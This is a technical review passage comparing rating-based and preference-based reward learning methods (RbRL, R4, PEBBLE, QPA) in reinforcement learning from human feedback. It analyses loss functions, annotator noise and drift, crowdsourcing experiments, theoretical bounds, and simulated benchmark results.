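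### The midpoint criticism

Kharyal and colleagues criticise RbRL for pulling every trajectory in a class towards the midpoint of its band. Two "good" trajectories may differ greatly in quality, but the loss favours a reward model that gives them the same return. They prove that the annotator's true reward function therefore does not always minimise the RbRL loss, even if every rating is correct. The R4 loss puts no constraint on returns within a class, and the true reward always minimises it.

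The objection to squeezing the classes is sound, but the midpoint is the wrong target for two of them. When the exponent in the RbRL formula is multiplied out, the term $\tilde R^2$ is the same for every class and cancels. The slope of the loss for a clip with rating $c$ is then

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial \tilde R} = 2k\,(\bar m - m_c)$$

where $m_c$ is the midpoint of that class and $\bar m$ is the average of all the midpoints, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The lowest class has the lowest midpoint, so for a "bad" clip the slope is always positive and the loss keeps falling until the return reaches 0. By the same reasoning, RbRL pushes "good" clips towards 1. Only the middle classes settle inside their bands. With the boundaries from the table, the best return for a "neutral" clip is 0.54 when $k=30$, which is close to the midpoint of 0.55, but 0.66 when $k=1$.

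The effect of this squeezing also depends on $k$. For a "bad" clip with a return of 0.1, well inside its band, the slope is only 0.04 when $k=30$, so differences between bad clips can remain. When $k=1$, the slope is 0.55, because the model never assigns high probability to any rating, and training keeps pushing the returns of clips that are already in the right band.

In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tried an alternative formula based on the squared distance from each midpoint. This does not remove the squeezing. The two formulas are identical when all the bands have the same width. When the widths vary, the only difference is that the original formula gives wider bands a higher probability.

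### What R4's guarantee requires

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's solution set is complete and minimal, meaning that it contains all the reward functions, and only those, that the network can represent and that rank every trajectory above every trajectory with a lower rating. Any method that narrowed the set further would need extra assumptions and might exclude the true reward.

The guarantee does not determine which function in the set training will find. With only two classes, the set includes every reward function that ranks all the good trajectories above all the bad ones, however it orders the trajectories within each group. These are also exactly the functions that satisfy every possible preference derived by pairing trajectories from different classes. R4 thus preserves all the order in the ratings but has no information about how large the differences are.

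The theorem requires exact ranks, which a differentiable sort does not always produce. A second version allows an error in each rank of up to $(\sqrt{2n}-2)/(n-2)$, which is 0.45 for three classes and 0.41 for four. Soft ranking can exceed this limit. In an example from Kharyal and colleagues, three returns should have ranks 1, 0 and 2 but receive 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5, so one rank is off by 0.7. With less smoothing, the sort returned the exact ranks in most of their examples.

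The most important assumption is that the annotator makes no errors. Each class must correspond to a range of returns under the annotator's own reward function, and every trajectory must be in the right class. Non-experts make errors. If someone presses the wrong key and rates a fall "good", their true reward function no longer fits the ratings, because it assigns the fall a lower return than trajectories rated "neutral". The set of reward functions that fit the ratings perfectly would then exclude the one that training is supposed to find.

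Kharyal and colleagues therefore analyse noisy ratings separately. They show that the expected loss for one trajectory is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\rho - c)^2\big] = (\hat\rho - \mu)^2 + \text{Var}(c)$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating that the annotator would give it. The second term does not depend on the reward model, so training fits the ranks to the average ratings. Frequent mistakes do no lasting harm if they leave those averages in the right order. But the analysis ignores the effect of errors on which trajectories R4 draws, and it does not help if annotators share a misconception, such as mistaking frantic movement for speed.

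Averaging also makes the spacing of the scale matter again. If annotators rate a run 0 in 60% of cases and 2 in the rest, its average rating is 0.8, so R4 should rank it below a run that everyone rates 1. Whether that ranking is right depends on how much better a 2 is than a 1, and a method based on order was supposed to avoid that question.

In a simulation, Kharyal and colleagues moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class at random. R4 with 80% of its ratings altered did about as well as RbRL with 10% altered. Their analysis predicts that R4 should tolerate one-step errors in both directions. Neither this analysis nor that of El Asri and colleagues covers an annotator whose errors consistently favour one kind of behaviour.

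### How many classes to use

White and colleagues used the Cheetah robot to test how the number of rating classes affects RbRL. One of the authors rated clips on scales of two to eight classes, with three training runs for each scale. RbRL did better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The researchers suggest that with too many classes, people can no longer attach a clear meaning to each one.

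The evidence for this explanation is weak. All the ratings came from one person, who had helped to design the method and knew which scale was in use. Three runs per scale length are also too few to distinguish neighbouring lengths. The problem may lie partly in the algorithm. In the researchers' simulations, where the annotator could not get confused, a longer scale still lowered RbRL's returns on the Quadruped robot. An annotator with no knowledge of the task might struggle with fewer than eight classes, but the test cannot show this.

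The best number of rating classes probably depends on the task. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the human annotator with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an AI model that can interpret images. In three runs per setting, two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, and three worked best for opening a drawer. Four classes did worse on both tasks. The researchers point out that a puck is either in the hole or not, while a drawer can be partly open. This reasoning also applies to human annotators, though they may not make the same errors as Gemini.

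R4 makes it easier to change the scale during training. In the simulated Walker task, for example, Kharyal and colleagues began with 16 narrow classes so that the simulated annotator could distinguish between poor early attempts. After the first 40 ratings, they merged some classes, leaving ten.

### When almost every clip is bad

An untrained agent rarely does anything well, so early ratings are mostly "bad". Rose and colleagues attribute the cases where RbRL gets worse with more classes to this imbalance, since adding classes leaves even fewer clips in the higher ones. White and colleagues also warn that a long training run can produce a very unbalanced set of ratings.

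Luu and colleagues explain how imbalanced ratings disrupt RbRL. Their version rescales the returns and sets the boundaries separately for each batch of training clips. If 95% of all ratings are "bad", about a fifth of random batches of 32 clips contain only clips rated "bad". Rescaling still spreads the returns in such a batch from 0 to 1, so the least bad clip gets the value a good clip should have. The batch also has no other classes from which to set useful boundaries. In their experiments, the reward model often learned to predict the most common rating for every clip.

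This problem affects preferences less, because a comparison between two bad clips still produces a winner and a loser. Luu and colleagues corrected the imbalance for ratings by including every class in each batch and giving rare classes more weight in the loss. This helped particularly on two of their three robot-arm tasks.

R4 also includes every class in each draw, so one mistaken rating in a rare class can influence the reward model as much as dozens of ratings in a common one. If an annotator rates only one clip "very good", R4 uses that clip in all 64 draws of every update, while a clip from a class of 60 appears in about one of them. Some participants in the R4 user study did put only one clip in a class.

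Mistaken ratings require a separate remedy. Luu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual rating, which for each clip equals $2(1 - Q_\sigma(c))$. In the example from the table, the loss for a rating of "good" is then 1.95 instead of 3.74, and the loss for any rating is at most 2. The rating's influence on the predicted return falls to about a twentieth of its value under cross-entropy. As with the 10% allowance for careless answers to preference questions, a surprising rating has little effect even if it is correct.

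This change improved the original RbRL more than balancing the classes did. An adaptation of the 10% allowance did not help in the drawer task. Luu and colleagues suggest that the error rate is hard to estimate with several classes. Each result comes from three runs with ratings from Gemini.

### When the annotator's standards drift

An annotator who has watched a robot twitch on the floor for ten minutes may rate its first clumsy shuffle "good". Twenty minutes later, when the robot can run, the same person may rate a jog "neutral". The stored ratings then imply that shuffling is better than jogging.

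None of the three losses can detect this. Regression gives the shuffle a higher target than the jog, RbRL assigns it to a higher band, and R4 trains the model to rank it higher. Collecting more ratings does not average out the error, because early clips consistently get generous ratings and later ones get harsh ratings. Comparing the shuffle and the jog directly would avoid it.

White and colleagues acknowledge that attention and fatigue can make ratings inconsistent, but leave measuring and solving the problem to future work. Kharyal and colleagues cite research on how people recalibrate their standards over time as a reason to let annotators add rating classes. In their user study, someone who had already given the lowest rating could rate a later, worse clip −1. Adding classes keeps annotators from running out of scale, but it doesn't help when "good" means something different by the end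 of a session. To correct for that, the annotator would have to rate some early clips again.

### Sensitivity to training settings

RbRL has more settings than preference learning, and its results depend heavily on them. Rose and colleagues varied eight of these settings using simulated ratings, in a study they describe as work in progress. They tried values of the noise parameter $k$ from 0.1 to 10 on three robots, each with two and with six rating classes. With the original formula, $k = 1$ gave the highest average return in four of the six cases.

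That result is strange if $k$ measures how reliable the annotator is, because the simulated annotator made no errors and a high value should have suited it best. With two classes, $k=1$ and a boundary at 0.5, the modeled probability of a "good" rating never exceeds 62%, even for the best clip. In practice, the effect of $k$ on training seems to matter more than how well it describes the annotator.

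Standard neural network settings also had large effects. With two classes on Cheetah, changing the activation function, which shapes each unit's output, raised the return from 130 to almost 300. The best values varied between tasks and with the number of classes. On Walker, a learning rate of 0.0005 was best overall, but with six classes it produced a return of 583, compared with 791 for 0.0003. Many of these comparisons rest on three to five runs, and on Quadruped the standard errors were often a third of the average or more, so some settings may have appeared best by chance.

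Rose and colleagues also varied the simulated annotator's strictness on the Cheetah task by moving the thresholds for higher ratings. The original formula worked best with lower thresholds for six rating classes than for two. Experimenters cannot adjust a real annotator's standard to suit the algorithm.

These effects complicate comparisons between ratings and preferences, because a poor result for ratings may reflect badly chosen settings. Rose and colleagues chose their settings by checking which ones produced the most environment reward, but this is impossible for someone who collects ratings because no reward formula exists. That person would have to use values that worked for other tasks or ask people to judge the results of each setting.

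## When a noisy comparison is worth more than a noisy score

Asking people to compare two things directly can be more accurate than turning their scores into a comparison, if they can compare the two without scoring either. For example, most people can see which of two friends standing back to back is taller, even when the difference is only 2 cm, but their guesses at each friend's height may be off by 5 cm. If they guessed both heights and subtracted, the typical error in the difference would be about 7 cm, and they would often pick the wrong friend.

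### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They ran seven tasks, each with 100 workers paid 20 cents apiece. Each worker was randomly assigned either to score items one by one or to pick the larger item in each pair. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons. If a worker estimated that one pair of cities was 500 miles apart and the next pair 800 miles apart, that counted as choosing the second pair. Two equal scores counted as half an error.

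| Task | Error: comparisons | Error: scores | Median time: comparisons | Median time: scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
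| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had fewer errors and took less time than scores in all seven tasks. The most striking result was for distances, where workers' mileage estimates identified the longer distance about as often as guessing would (50%), while workers who compared the distances directly were right 83% of the time. That gap would be very unlikely if people compared distances by first estimating each one.

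Some of the other gaps are weaker evidence. With about 50 workers in each group, the two-point gap for taglines could easily be due to chance. The taglines and search results also have no correct answers, so "error" for those tasks means how often workers disagreed with each other, and workers can agree and still be wrong.

The times are for a whole task, not for one answer. If each of the ten photographs appeared in only one pair, workers gave ten scores in 70 seconds, or 7 seconds per score, and five comparisons in 31 seconds, or about 6 seconds per comparison. Comparisons would then be faster per photograph but only slightly faster per answer.

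The largest gap may also overstate the problem with ratings. To score a distance or a piano note, a worker has to know roughly how big a mile or a hertz is, but a scale from "bad" to "good" requires no such knowledge. The tagline and search result tasks, where workers judged quality subjectively, are closest to rating a robot's behaviour, and their gaps were only two and five points.

### Estimates from five workers

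A single comparison carries little information, so the format with the lower error per answer may still give worse estimates. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to recover the true values in three of the tasks. They drew five workers at random from each group, estimated the values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. For comparisons they used the Thurstone model, which is like the Bradley-Terry model but uses a normal distribution instead of a logistic one. Estimates from comparisons have no units such as miles or hertz, so the researchers rescaled all the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1.

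They measured the average squared error and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient when there are no ties:

| Task | Squared error: comparisons | Squared error: scores | Kendall's tau: comparisons | Kendall's tau: scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

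Scores and comparisons effectively tied on squared error for spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates per answer. Scores did better by only 0.008, while the squared error varied between draws with a standard deviation of 0.12 for comparisons and 0.21 for scores. Comparisons did better for piano notes, but that difference is also small next to a standard deviation of about 0.3. Only the distance task had a clear difference in squared error, although comparisons put the items in a better order in all three tasks.

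The test puts each format at a disadvantage. The rescaling discards the absolute level, which only scores provide. The test also gave both formats five workers rather than equal time. Workers who gave scores had taken between two and nearly four times as long, so with equal paid time the comparisons would have come from more people.

### How much less noise is enough

Shah and colleagues also derived how the two kinds of noise translate into errors in the estimates. Suppose there are $d$ items and $n$ answers, spread evenly over the items or over all possible pairs. A score is the item's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_s$. In a comparison, the worker perceives the difference in quality between two items plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and reports only which item seems better. The theorem concerns the minimax error, the error of the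 best possible estimation method in the case that is hardest for it. For scores, the squared error per item is

$$E_{\text{scores}} = \frac{d\,\sigma_s^2}{n}$$

For comparisons, the theorem gives a range:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_p^2}{n} \;\le\; E_{\text{comparisons}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_p^2}{n}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the probability of a right answer multiplied by the probability of a wrong one, for the most unequal pair the model allows. It is largest, at 1/4, when right and wrong answers are equally likely even for that pair, and it approaches zero as the right answer becomes nearly certain.

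Both errors grow in proportion to the number of items and shrink in proportion to the number of answers, so collecting more answers doesn't change which format is better. That depends only on the relative noise of the two formats, which the researchers recommend measuring in a small pilot with items whose true values are known.

The theorem's constants are too loose to provide a usable threshold. Since $\kappa$ is at most 1/4, the upper constant $5/\kappa^2$ is at least 80, so even in the most favourable case the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if the noise in scores has a standard deviation about nine times that of the noise in comparisons. If qualities range from −1 to 1 and $\sigma_p$ is 1, the required ratio is about 100. The theorem guarantees that scores are better only if their noise is less than about a seventieth of the noise in comparisons. Almost any real task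 falls between these limits, where the theorem does not determine which method is better.

The true threshold is much lower. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) ran simulations with the same range of qualities and $\sigma_p = 1$, and found constants of at most about 9, where the theorem allows about 10,000. Comparisons would then at least match scores once the noise in scores was three times the noise in comparisons.

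When the differences in quality are small relative to the noise and there are many answers, standard statistical theory shows that the constant is exactly $\pi/4$, or about 0.79. With equal noise, a comparison is therefore worth slightly more than a score, partly because it tells us about two items at once. Comparisons have a lower squared error than scores if $\sigma_p^2$ is less than about 1.27 times $\sigma_s^2$. If people compared items by scoring both and subtracting, $\sigma_p^2$ would be twice $\sigma_s^2$, and comparisons would have a squared error 57% higher than scores.

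That calculation assumes both formats collect the same number of answers. If annotators instead watch the same number of clips in each format, they make half as many comparisons as scores, and $\sigma_p^2$ must be below about 0.64 times $\sigma_s^2$. A direct comparison then has to be clearly more precise than a score for a single clip. The requirement is stricter for obvious pairs. When two items differ by twice $\sigma_p$, nearly everyone gives the same answer, so a comparison carries only about a fifth as much information about the size of the difference as it does for a close pair.

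### Which pairs to compare

An experimenter who collects comparisons also has to choose the pairs, and a bad choice can waste most of the answers. If the clips fall into two groups and no clip in one is ever compared with a clip in the other, the experimenter can't tell how the two groups compare, however many answers are collected.

Even when the compared pairs connect all the clips, some differences between clips can be poorly estimated. Suppose 100 clips form two groups of 50, with every pair inside each group compared and a single pair linking the groups. That makes 2,451 pairs, so if 5,000 answers are spread evenly over them, only about two answers go to the link. Those two answers alone determine the estimate of how much better one group is than the other. A chain, in which each clip is compared only with the next one, has a similar weakness, because the estimated difference between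 the first and last clips is a sum of 99 estimates, each with its own error.

Shah and colleagues proved that in both of these designs the total squared error can grow at least as fast as $d^3/n$. With good designs it grows only as $d^2/n$. For 100 clips, these rates differ by a factor of 100, ignoring constants. Comparing all pairs is a good design, but it requires 4,950 pairs. An expander design, in which each clip is compared with a few others scattered across the whole set, has the same growth rate and needs only 200 pairs if each clip is compared with four others.

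Comparing every clip with one fixed reference clip is also a good design. It resembles a two-class rating, in which the annotator compares each clip with an imagined standard, except that the reference clip stays the same throughout the session.

Preference-based RL can easily produce the two-group design. QPA selects clips only from the agent's latest behaviour, so annotators rarely compare early clips with late ones. The damage is probably smaller than the theorem implies, because the theorem treats items as unrelated, whereas a neural network also learns about a clip from similar clips. Still, a few comparisons between old and new clips would be a simple safeguard.

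### When ratings distort the reward

The analysis so far assumes that errors average out and that everyone uses the same scale. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, drop this assumption for ratings and study the policy learned from them. A contextual bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with a single step, such as a language model giving one answer to a prompt. The learner has a fixed set of $n$ human judgements, and its policy is evaluated by how much less reward it earns on average than the best policy.

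In their model, an annotator's average rating always rises with the true reward, so on average the annotator ranks the actions correctly. But the ratings can stretch some differences and shrink others. In their main example, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average rating is the square of the reward, so actions worth 0.9 and 0.5 get average ratings of 0.81 and 0.25. The random errors also grow with the reward and are occasionally very large.

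The learner averages the ratings for each action and subtracts a penalty, which is larger for actions with few ratings so that one lucky rating does not win. Ji and colleagues prove two negative results for this method:

- **Some actions have few ratings.** If the data is only sure to cover what the best policy would do, there are problems in which the learned policy loses a fixed amount of reward however many ratings it gets. Extreme errors are more common than the penalty allows for, so a bad action with a few very high ratings can still come out on top. A learner that knew the exact distribution of the errors could set a large enough penalty, but nobody knows this distribution for real annotators.
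- **All actions have equally many ratings.** In the squared example, the loss can shrink as slowly as $1/n^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many ratings. Squaring nearly erases differences between low rewards. Actions worth 0 and 0.1 get average ratings of 0 and 0.01, which are hard to tell apart.

For preferences, the researchers first assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true, undistorted rewards. If a learner fits this model and allows for its own uncertainty, its loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes only four times as many preferences. However, the bound on this loss contains a constant that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. With ten states, ten actions and rewards of up to 1, the constant is about 22,000. The bound therefore shows how fast the loss eventually shrinks but guarantees almost nothing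 for a dataset of realistic size.

This comparison is uneven, because it distorts the ratings and leaves the preferences alone. Ji and colleagues therefore repeat it with preferences that follow the same distorted rewards, in the simplest possible problem, with one state and two actions. They also give the ratings better-behaved random errors. The advantage of preferences disappears. The numbers of ratings and preferences needed to find the better action satisfy

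$$\frac{n_{\text{ratings}}}{n_{\text{preferences}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is, roughly, the variance of the errors in the ratings. Ratings need fewer answers whenever $\sigma^2$ is at most 4. On a scale from 0 to 1, that includes errors with a standard deviation twice as wide as the whole scale.

This second result is less damaging to preferences than it looks, because it relies on a model in which they are very noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when rewards differ by at most 1, annotators choose the worse of two actions at least 27% of the time, even if one is the best possible and the other the worst. The noise in ratings, however, can be arbitrarily small. Annotators who compare more reliably than the model predicts would need to provide fewer preferences.

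Each theorem depends on what it assumes about people's errors, so resolving the dispute requires measuring those errors. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of preference-based methods that people's preferences probably contain less bias and noise than their ratings. Their inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since a method can succeed for many other reasons.

### What miscalibrated scores still reveal

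Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that keeping only each annotator's ranking and discarding the scores wastes information, even when annotators distort their scores in unknown ways. In their basic case, two reviewers each score a different one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer gives better items higher scores but may otherwise use any scale. Neither reviewer sees both items, so a method based on rankings can only guess which is better.

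Picking the item with the higher score does not reliably beat guessing. If one reviewer always scores higher than the other, this rule picks whichever item the generous reviewer received, which is the better one half of the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing for every possible pair of scales. A rule with some randomness does. If the scores are $y_1$ and $y_2$, it picks the item with the higher score with probability

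$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{|y_1 - y_2|}{1 + |y_1 - y_2|}\right)$$

and the other item otherwise, so the larger the gap, the more likely it is to trust the scores.

Suppose the items are worth 0.8 and 0.3, and the generous reviewer adds 1 to every score. If this reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule picks the better item with probability 0.80. If the reviewers are swapped, the better item scores 0.8 and the worse one 1.3. The scores now rank the items in the wrong order, but the gap is smaller, so the rule still picks the better item with probability 0.33. The average is 0.57, which is better than a coin toss. The same thing happens with any two scales, because the gap between the scores is wider when the more generous reviewer gets the better item.

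Wang and Shah extend the rule to larger problems. When many reviewers each score one of two items, they pair the reviewers at random, apply the random rule to each pair, and take a majority vote. This is guaranteed to do better than guessing, while comparing mean or median scores is not. When there are many items and each reviewer scores two of them, their method starts with a ranking that fits every reviewer's order, then uses the scores to decide the order of neighbours that could swap places without contradicting any reviewer. If all true rankings are equally likely beforehand, this recovers the full ranking more often than any method that uses only the reviewers' orders.

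The gain from the random rule can be very small. In a simulation in which one reviewer added 1 to every score, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, so it was right about 55% of the time. When both reviewers reported the true values, it was right only about 62% of the time, although picking the higher score would always have been right. The rule is therefore a poor choice when an experimenter has good reason to think that annotators share a scale.

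Wang and Shah had conference reviewing in mind and exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where, they note, a person's scores may contradict the same person's rankings, and rankings are often easier and faster to give. Their proof therefore does not conflict with the Mechanical Turk results. It refutes only the claim that different personal scales make scores worthless.

### The cost of unknown thresholds

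Wang and Shah also require a reviewer to give different scores to any two items of different quality. A short rating scale makes that impossible, since an annotator with only two classes has to put many clips of different quality in the same class. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) isolates this problem by removing every other source of error. All its users agree on the quality of every item and never make mistakes. Each user has a personal threshold, unknown to the experimenter, and rates an item "good" if its quality exceeds that threshold.

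One user can only divide the items into two groups, and asking the same person again adds nothing. Each new user with a different threshold can split one of the existing groups. Two items remain tied until someone arrives whose threshold lies between them. This can take extremely long if the items are very close, and the expected number of users needed for a complete ranking is provably infinite.

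They therefore calculate how good the ranking is after a given number of users. Their measure adds up how many places each item moves between the two most different rankings that still fit all the ratings. When there are many more users than items, and thresholds and qualities have the same distribution, this total is about

$$\frac{2n^2}{m}$$

for $n$ items and $m$ users. With 100 items and 1,000 users, the total is about 20 places. Reducing it to 2, which is the effect of swapping one pair of neighbours, takes about 10,000 users. Error-free comparisons can sort 100 items completely with no more than about 660 answers.

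A longer scale helps in proportion to its number of thresholds. A five-class scale has four thresholds, so it needs a quarter as many annotators as a two-class scale, provided that each annotator's thresholds are spread as randomly as those of separate annotators. The thresholds must also fall within the items' range of quality. If most clips are poor and most annotators' thresholds separate good from excellent, few ratings will distinguish one clip from another.

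Ratings do much better when a rough order is enough. With about as many users as items, a well-designed procedure needs on the order of $n \log n$ ratings to place each item, on average, within a fixed number of places of its true rank. The number of comparisons needed for sorting grows at the same rate, but sorting gives the exact order. Villemaud and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better for fine rankings.

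The result applies only partly to reward learning. Reward learning does not require a perfect ranking of the clips, and a reward model can use similarities between clips to estimate rewards within a class. But there is still a limit to what one person's ratings can distinguish, and a consistent annotator cannot overcome it by repeating them.

### Ratings first, comparisons later

Since ratings sort items roughly and comparisons separate close ones, an experimenter could collect both. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) provide a model that learns from both. The model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose quality it estimates along with the others, so both kinds of answer contribute to a single loss. They tested it on simulated answers about 100 items.

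Mixing ratings and comparisons did not help in the basic version of the test, where a comparison used as much of the budget as a rating, both allowed finely graded answers, and items were chosen at random. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split produced almost the same correlation with the items' true qualities at every budget, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

A mixture of ratings and comparisons did better than either alone after Fageot and colleagues changed several conditions. They gave the best items much more weight in the measure of success, and drew item qualities from a distribution in which a few items are far better than the rest. They also collected the ratings first and used them to steer the comparisons towards items that seemed good. The mixture did best even though each comparison now used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. In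 the most favourable case, where the model was also given each item's membership in one of five clusters, the weighted correlation rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. Any split that gave each format at least a tenth of the budget did about equally well.

That case had a budget equal to 1,000 ratings per item, which no annotation project would use. The mixture also did better with budgets of 5 to 15 ratings per item when the simulated annotators gave finely graded answers, but the gains were smaller.

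In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) study a more realistic budget of four ratings per item. The task is to pick the best few of 10 to 160 items, and an algorithm chooses each question based on the answers so far. Simulated annotators either rate one item thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which they get right 75% of the time, or compare two items, which they get right 85% of the time for a random pair. The researchers measure how much quality is lost by picking the wrong items, averaged over 1,000 runs in each setting.

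When the algorithm could choose freely, it spent most of the first half of its budget on ratings, then moved gradually to comparisons between items near the cut-off. Using only ratings led to losses 1.34 to 15.9 times as large as with this mixture. Using only comparisons did about as well as the mixture when a comparison cost as much as two ratings. When the cost rose to three ratings, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone but by 43% to 88% with the mixture, because the algorithm could replace some comparisons with ratings. A fixed schedule, with ratings for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the second, did worse than free choice in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%. The two exceptions were within the margin of error.

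The algorithm assumes that all annotators are equally accurate and have the same threshold for a thumbs-up. In Goldberger and Rudi's tests, giving annotators different thresholds made little difference, but giving them different accuracies raised the loss by up to 17%. The loss was highest when annotators were much more accurate than the algorithm assumed, up to 74% above that of an algorithm with the correct settings. In those cases, the algorithm became confident too soon that certain items were good and started comparing them early instead of rating the others.

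Ratings may be worth more in reward learning than in these simulations, where the task is to pick the best few items. The average quality of all the items doesn't affect that choice, so Goldberger and Rudi designed their algorithm not to value information about it. But an agent that can end an episode early needs to know the level of its rewards, and only ratings provide that.

The cost of a comparison matters just as much, and both simulation studies had to assume it. On the Mechanical Turk photograph task, a comparison may have taken no longer than a score. With video, if annotators spend most of their time watching the clips, a comparison costs about as much as two ratings. In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, comparisons alone did as well as the mixture at that cost.

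## Results with simulated annotators

A simulated annotator computes its answers from the environment reward. For a preference, it picks whichever of two clips has the higher total reward. For a rating, it compares one clip's total with a set of thresholds and reports the class the total falls into. If two Half Cheetah clips have total rewards of 12 and 17, and the thresholds are 10, 20 and 30, the annotator prefers the second clip but rates both clips 1.

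An error-free simulated annotator derives both ratings and preferences from the same returns, and it never gets tired or misreads the instructions. If agents trained on ratings and on preferences then perform differently, the cause must be the format or the algorithm that learns from it. But the simulation leaves out the main argument for preferences, that people compare more accurately than they score. The program does both perfectly, because it can detect a difference of 0.001 in return and its standards don't change over time.

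Researchers also have to choose the rating thresholds, and they do so knowing the environment reward. White and colleagues divided the largest possible range of clip returns into equal parts, and Metz and colleagues did the same with the range of returns in their data. Kharyal and colleagues set thresholds by hand for their tasks.

### Exact scores against comparisons

Christiano and colleagues replaced the preferences with the most informative rating possible, the exact total reward of each clip, and trained the reward model to predict these totals by minimizing squared error. Two exact totals are enough to tell which clip is better, so the totals contain all the information in an error-free preference and more.

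Preferences still worked much better than ratings on the simulated robots, in five runs with 700 labels each. In the Atari games, with three runs and 5,500 labels, preferences and ratings gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better.

According to the researchers, the regression is hard because the scale of the robots' rewards varies a lot. Suppose early clips have returns of around 5 and later ones around 500. A 10% error on a late clip adds 2,500 to the sum of squares, while predicting 0 for an early clip adds only 25. The model therefore learns little about the differences between weak clips, which the agent needs to start improving. The researchers avoided this problem in Atari by clipping the rewards, so that the model effectively predicted only their sign. They could not do this for the robots, because the relative size of the robots' rewards matters.

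This result is evidence against squared error on an unbounded scale, but it has limited bearing on ordinary ratings, because a rating from 1 to 10 can be off by at most 9 steps and neither RbRL nor R4 fits returns by squared error. It still shows that a more informative signal can produce a worse policy.

A learned reward may be a better training signal than the environment reward it approximates. Robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 error-free preferences did slightly better than robots trained on the environment reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit earlier, because it assigned positive values to behaviour that usually leads to high reward.

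### RbRL on two robots

White and colleagues compared RbRL with a preference method on two simulated robots, with ten runs per setting. Each method received 1,000 labels on Walker and 2,000 on Quadruped. Both chose clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed.

On Walker, RbRL improved with more rating classes and outperformed learning from preferences when it used five or six. On Quadruped, it outperformed learning from preferences when it used two or three classes, but adding more lowered its returns. White and colleagues suspect that their evenly spaced thresholds caused the decline.

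The effect of the number of classes is hard to interpret because the thresholds are evenly spaced, so each added class also lowers the first threshold. A clip must earn half of the maximum return to be rated above the lowest class on a two-class scale, but only a sixth on a six-class scale. The six-class scale therefore separates clips that earn 10% and 30% of the maximum, which are both "bad" on the two-class scale. The gain on Walker might come from this lower first threshold, which a two-class scale could also have.

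The comparison puts ratings at a disadvantage in two ways. With equal numbers of labels, the preference method learned from twice as many clips, and RbRL used network settings that other researchers had chosen for preferences. On the other hand, RbRL was tried with several scale lengths, which gave it more than one opportunity to outperform preferences, and White and colleagues name no scale length that did so on both robots. Someone who collects ratings for a task without a reward formula would have to choose the scale in advance.

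### R4 against four other methods

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL and three preference methods on six control tasks, with five runs each and the same number of labels for every method. The table gives the average final environment return and its standard deviation:

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 ± 173 | 77 ± 60 | 246 ± 214 | 367 ± 205 | 627 ± 199 |
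| Walker-stand | 594 ± 224 | 239 ± 133 | 154 ± 31 | 293 ± 114 | 215 ± 101 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 ± 61 | 111 ± 210 | 464 ± 187 | 496 ± 106 | 502 ± 113 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 ± 198 | 438 ± 339 | 107 ± 185 | 142 ± 194 | 59 ± 138 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 ± 86 | 467 ± 27 | 215 ± 234 | 120 ± 178 | 63 ± 120 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 ± 157 | 5 ± 3 | 30 ± 32 | 5 ± 3 | 6 ± 3 |

They conclude that R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods on three tasks and reached a significantly higher final return on four. Their statistics support a weaker claim. They made four comparisons per task, so they required a p-value below 0.0125. R4's advantage in learning speed, measured by the area under the learning curve, meets this threshold against all four methods only on Humanoid-stand. Relaxing the threshold to 0.05 adds only Cheetah-run.

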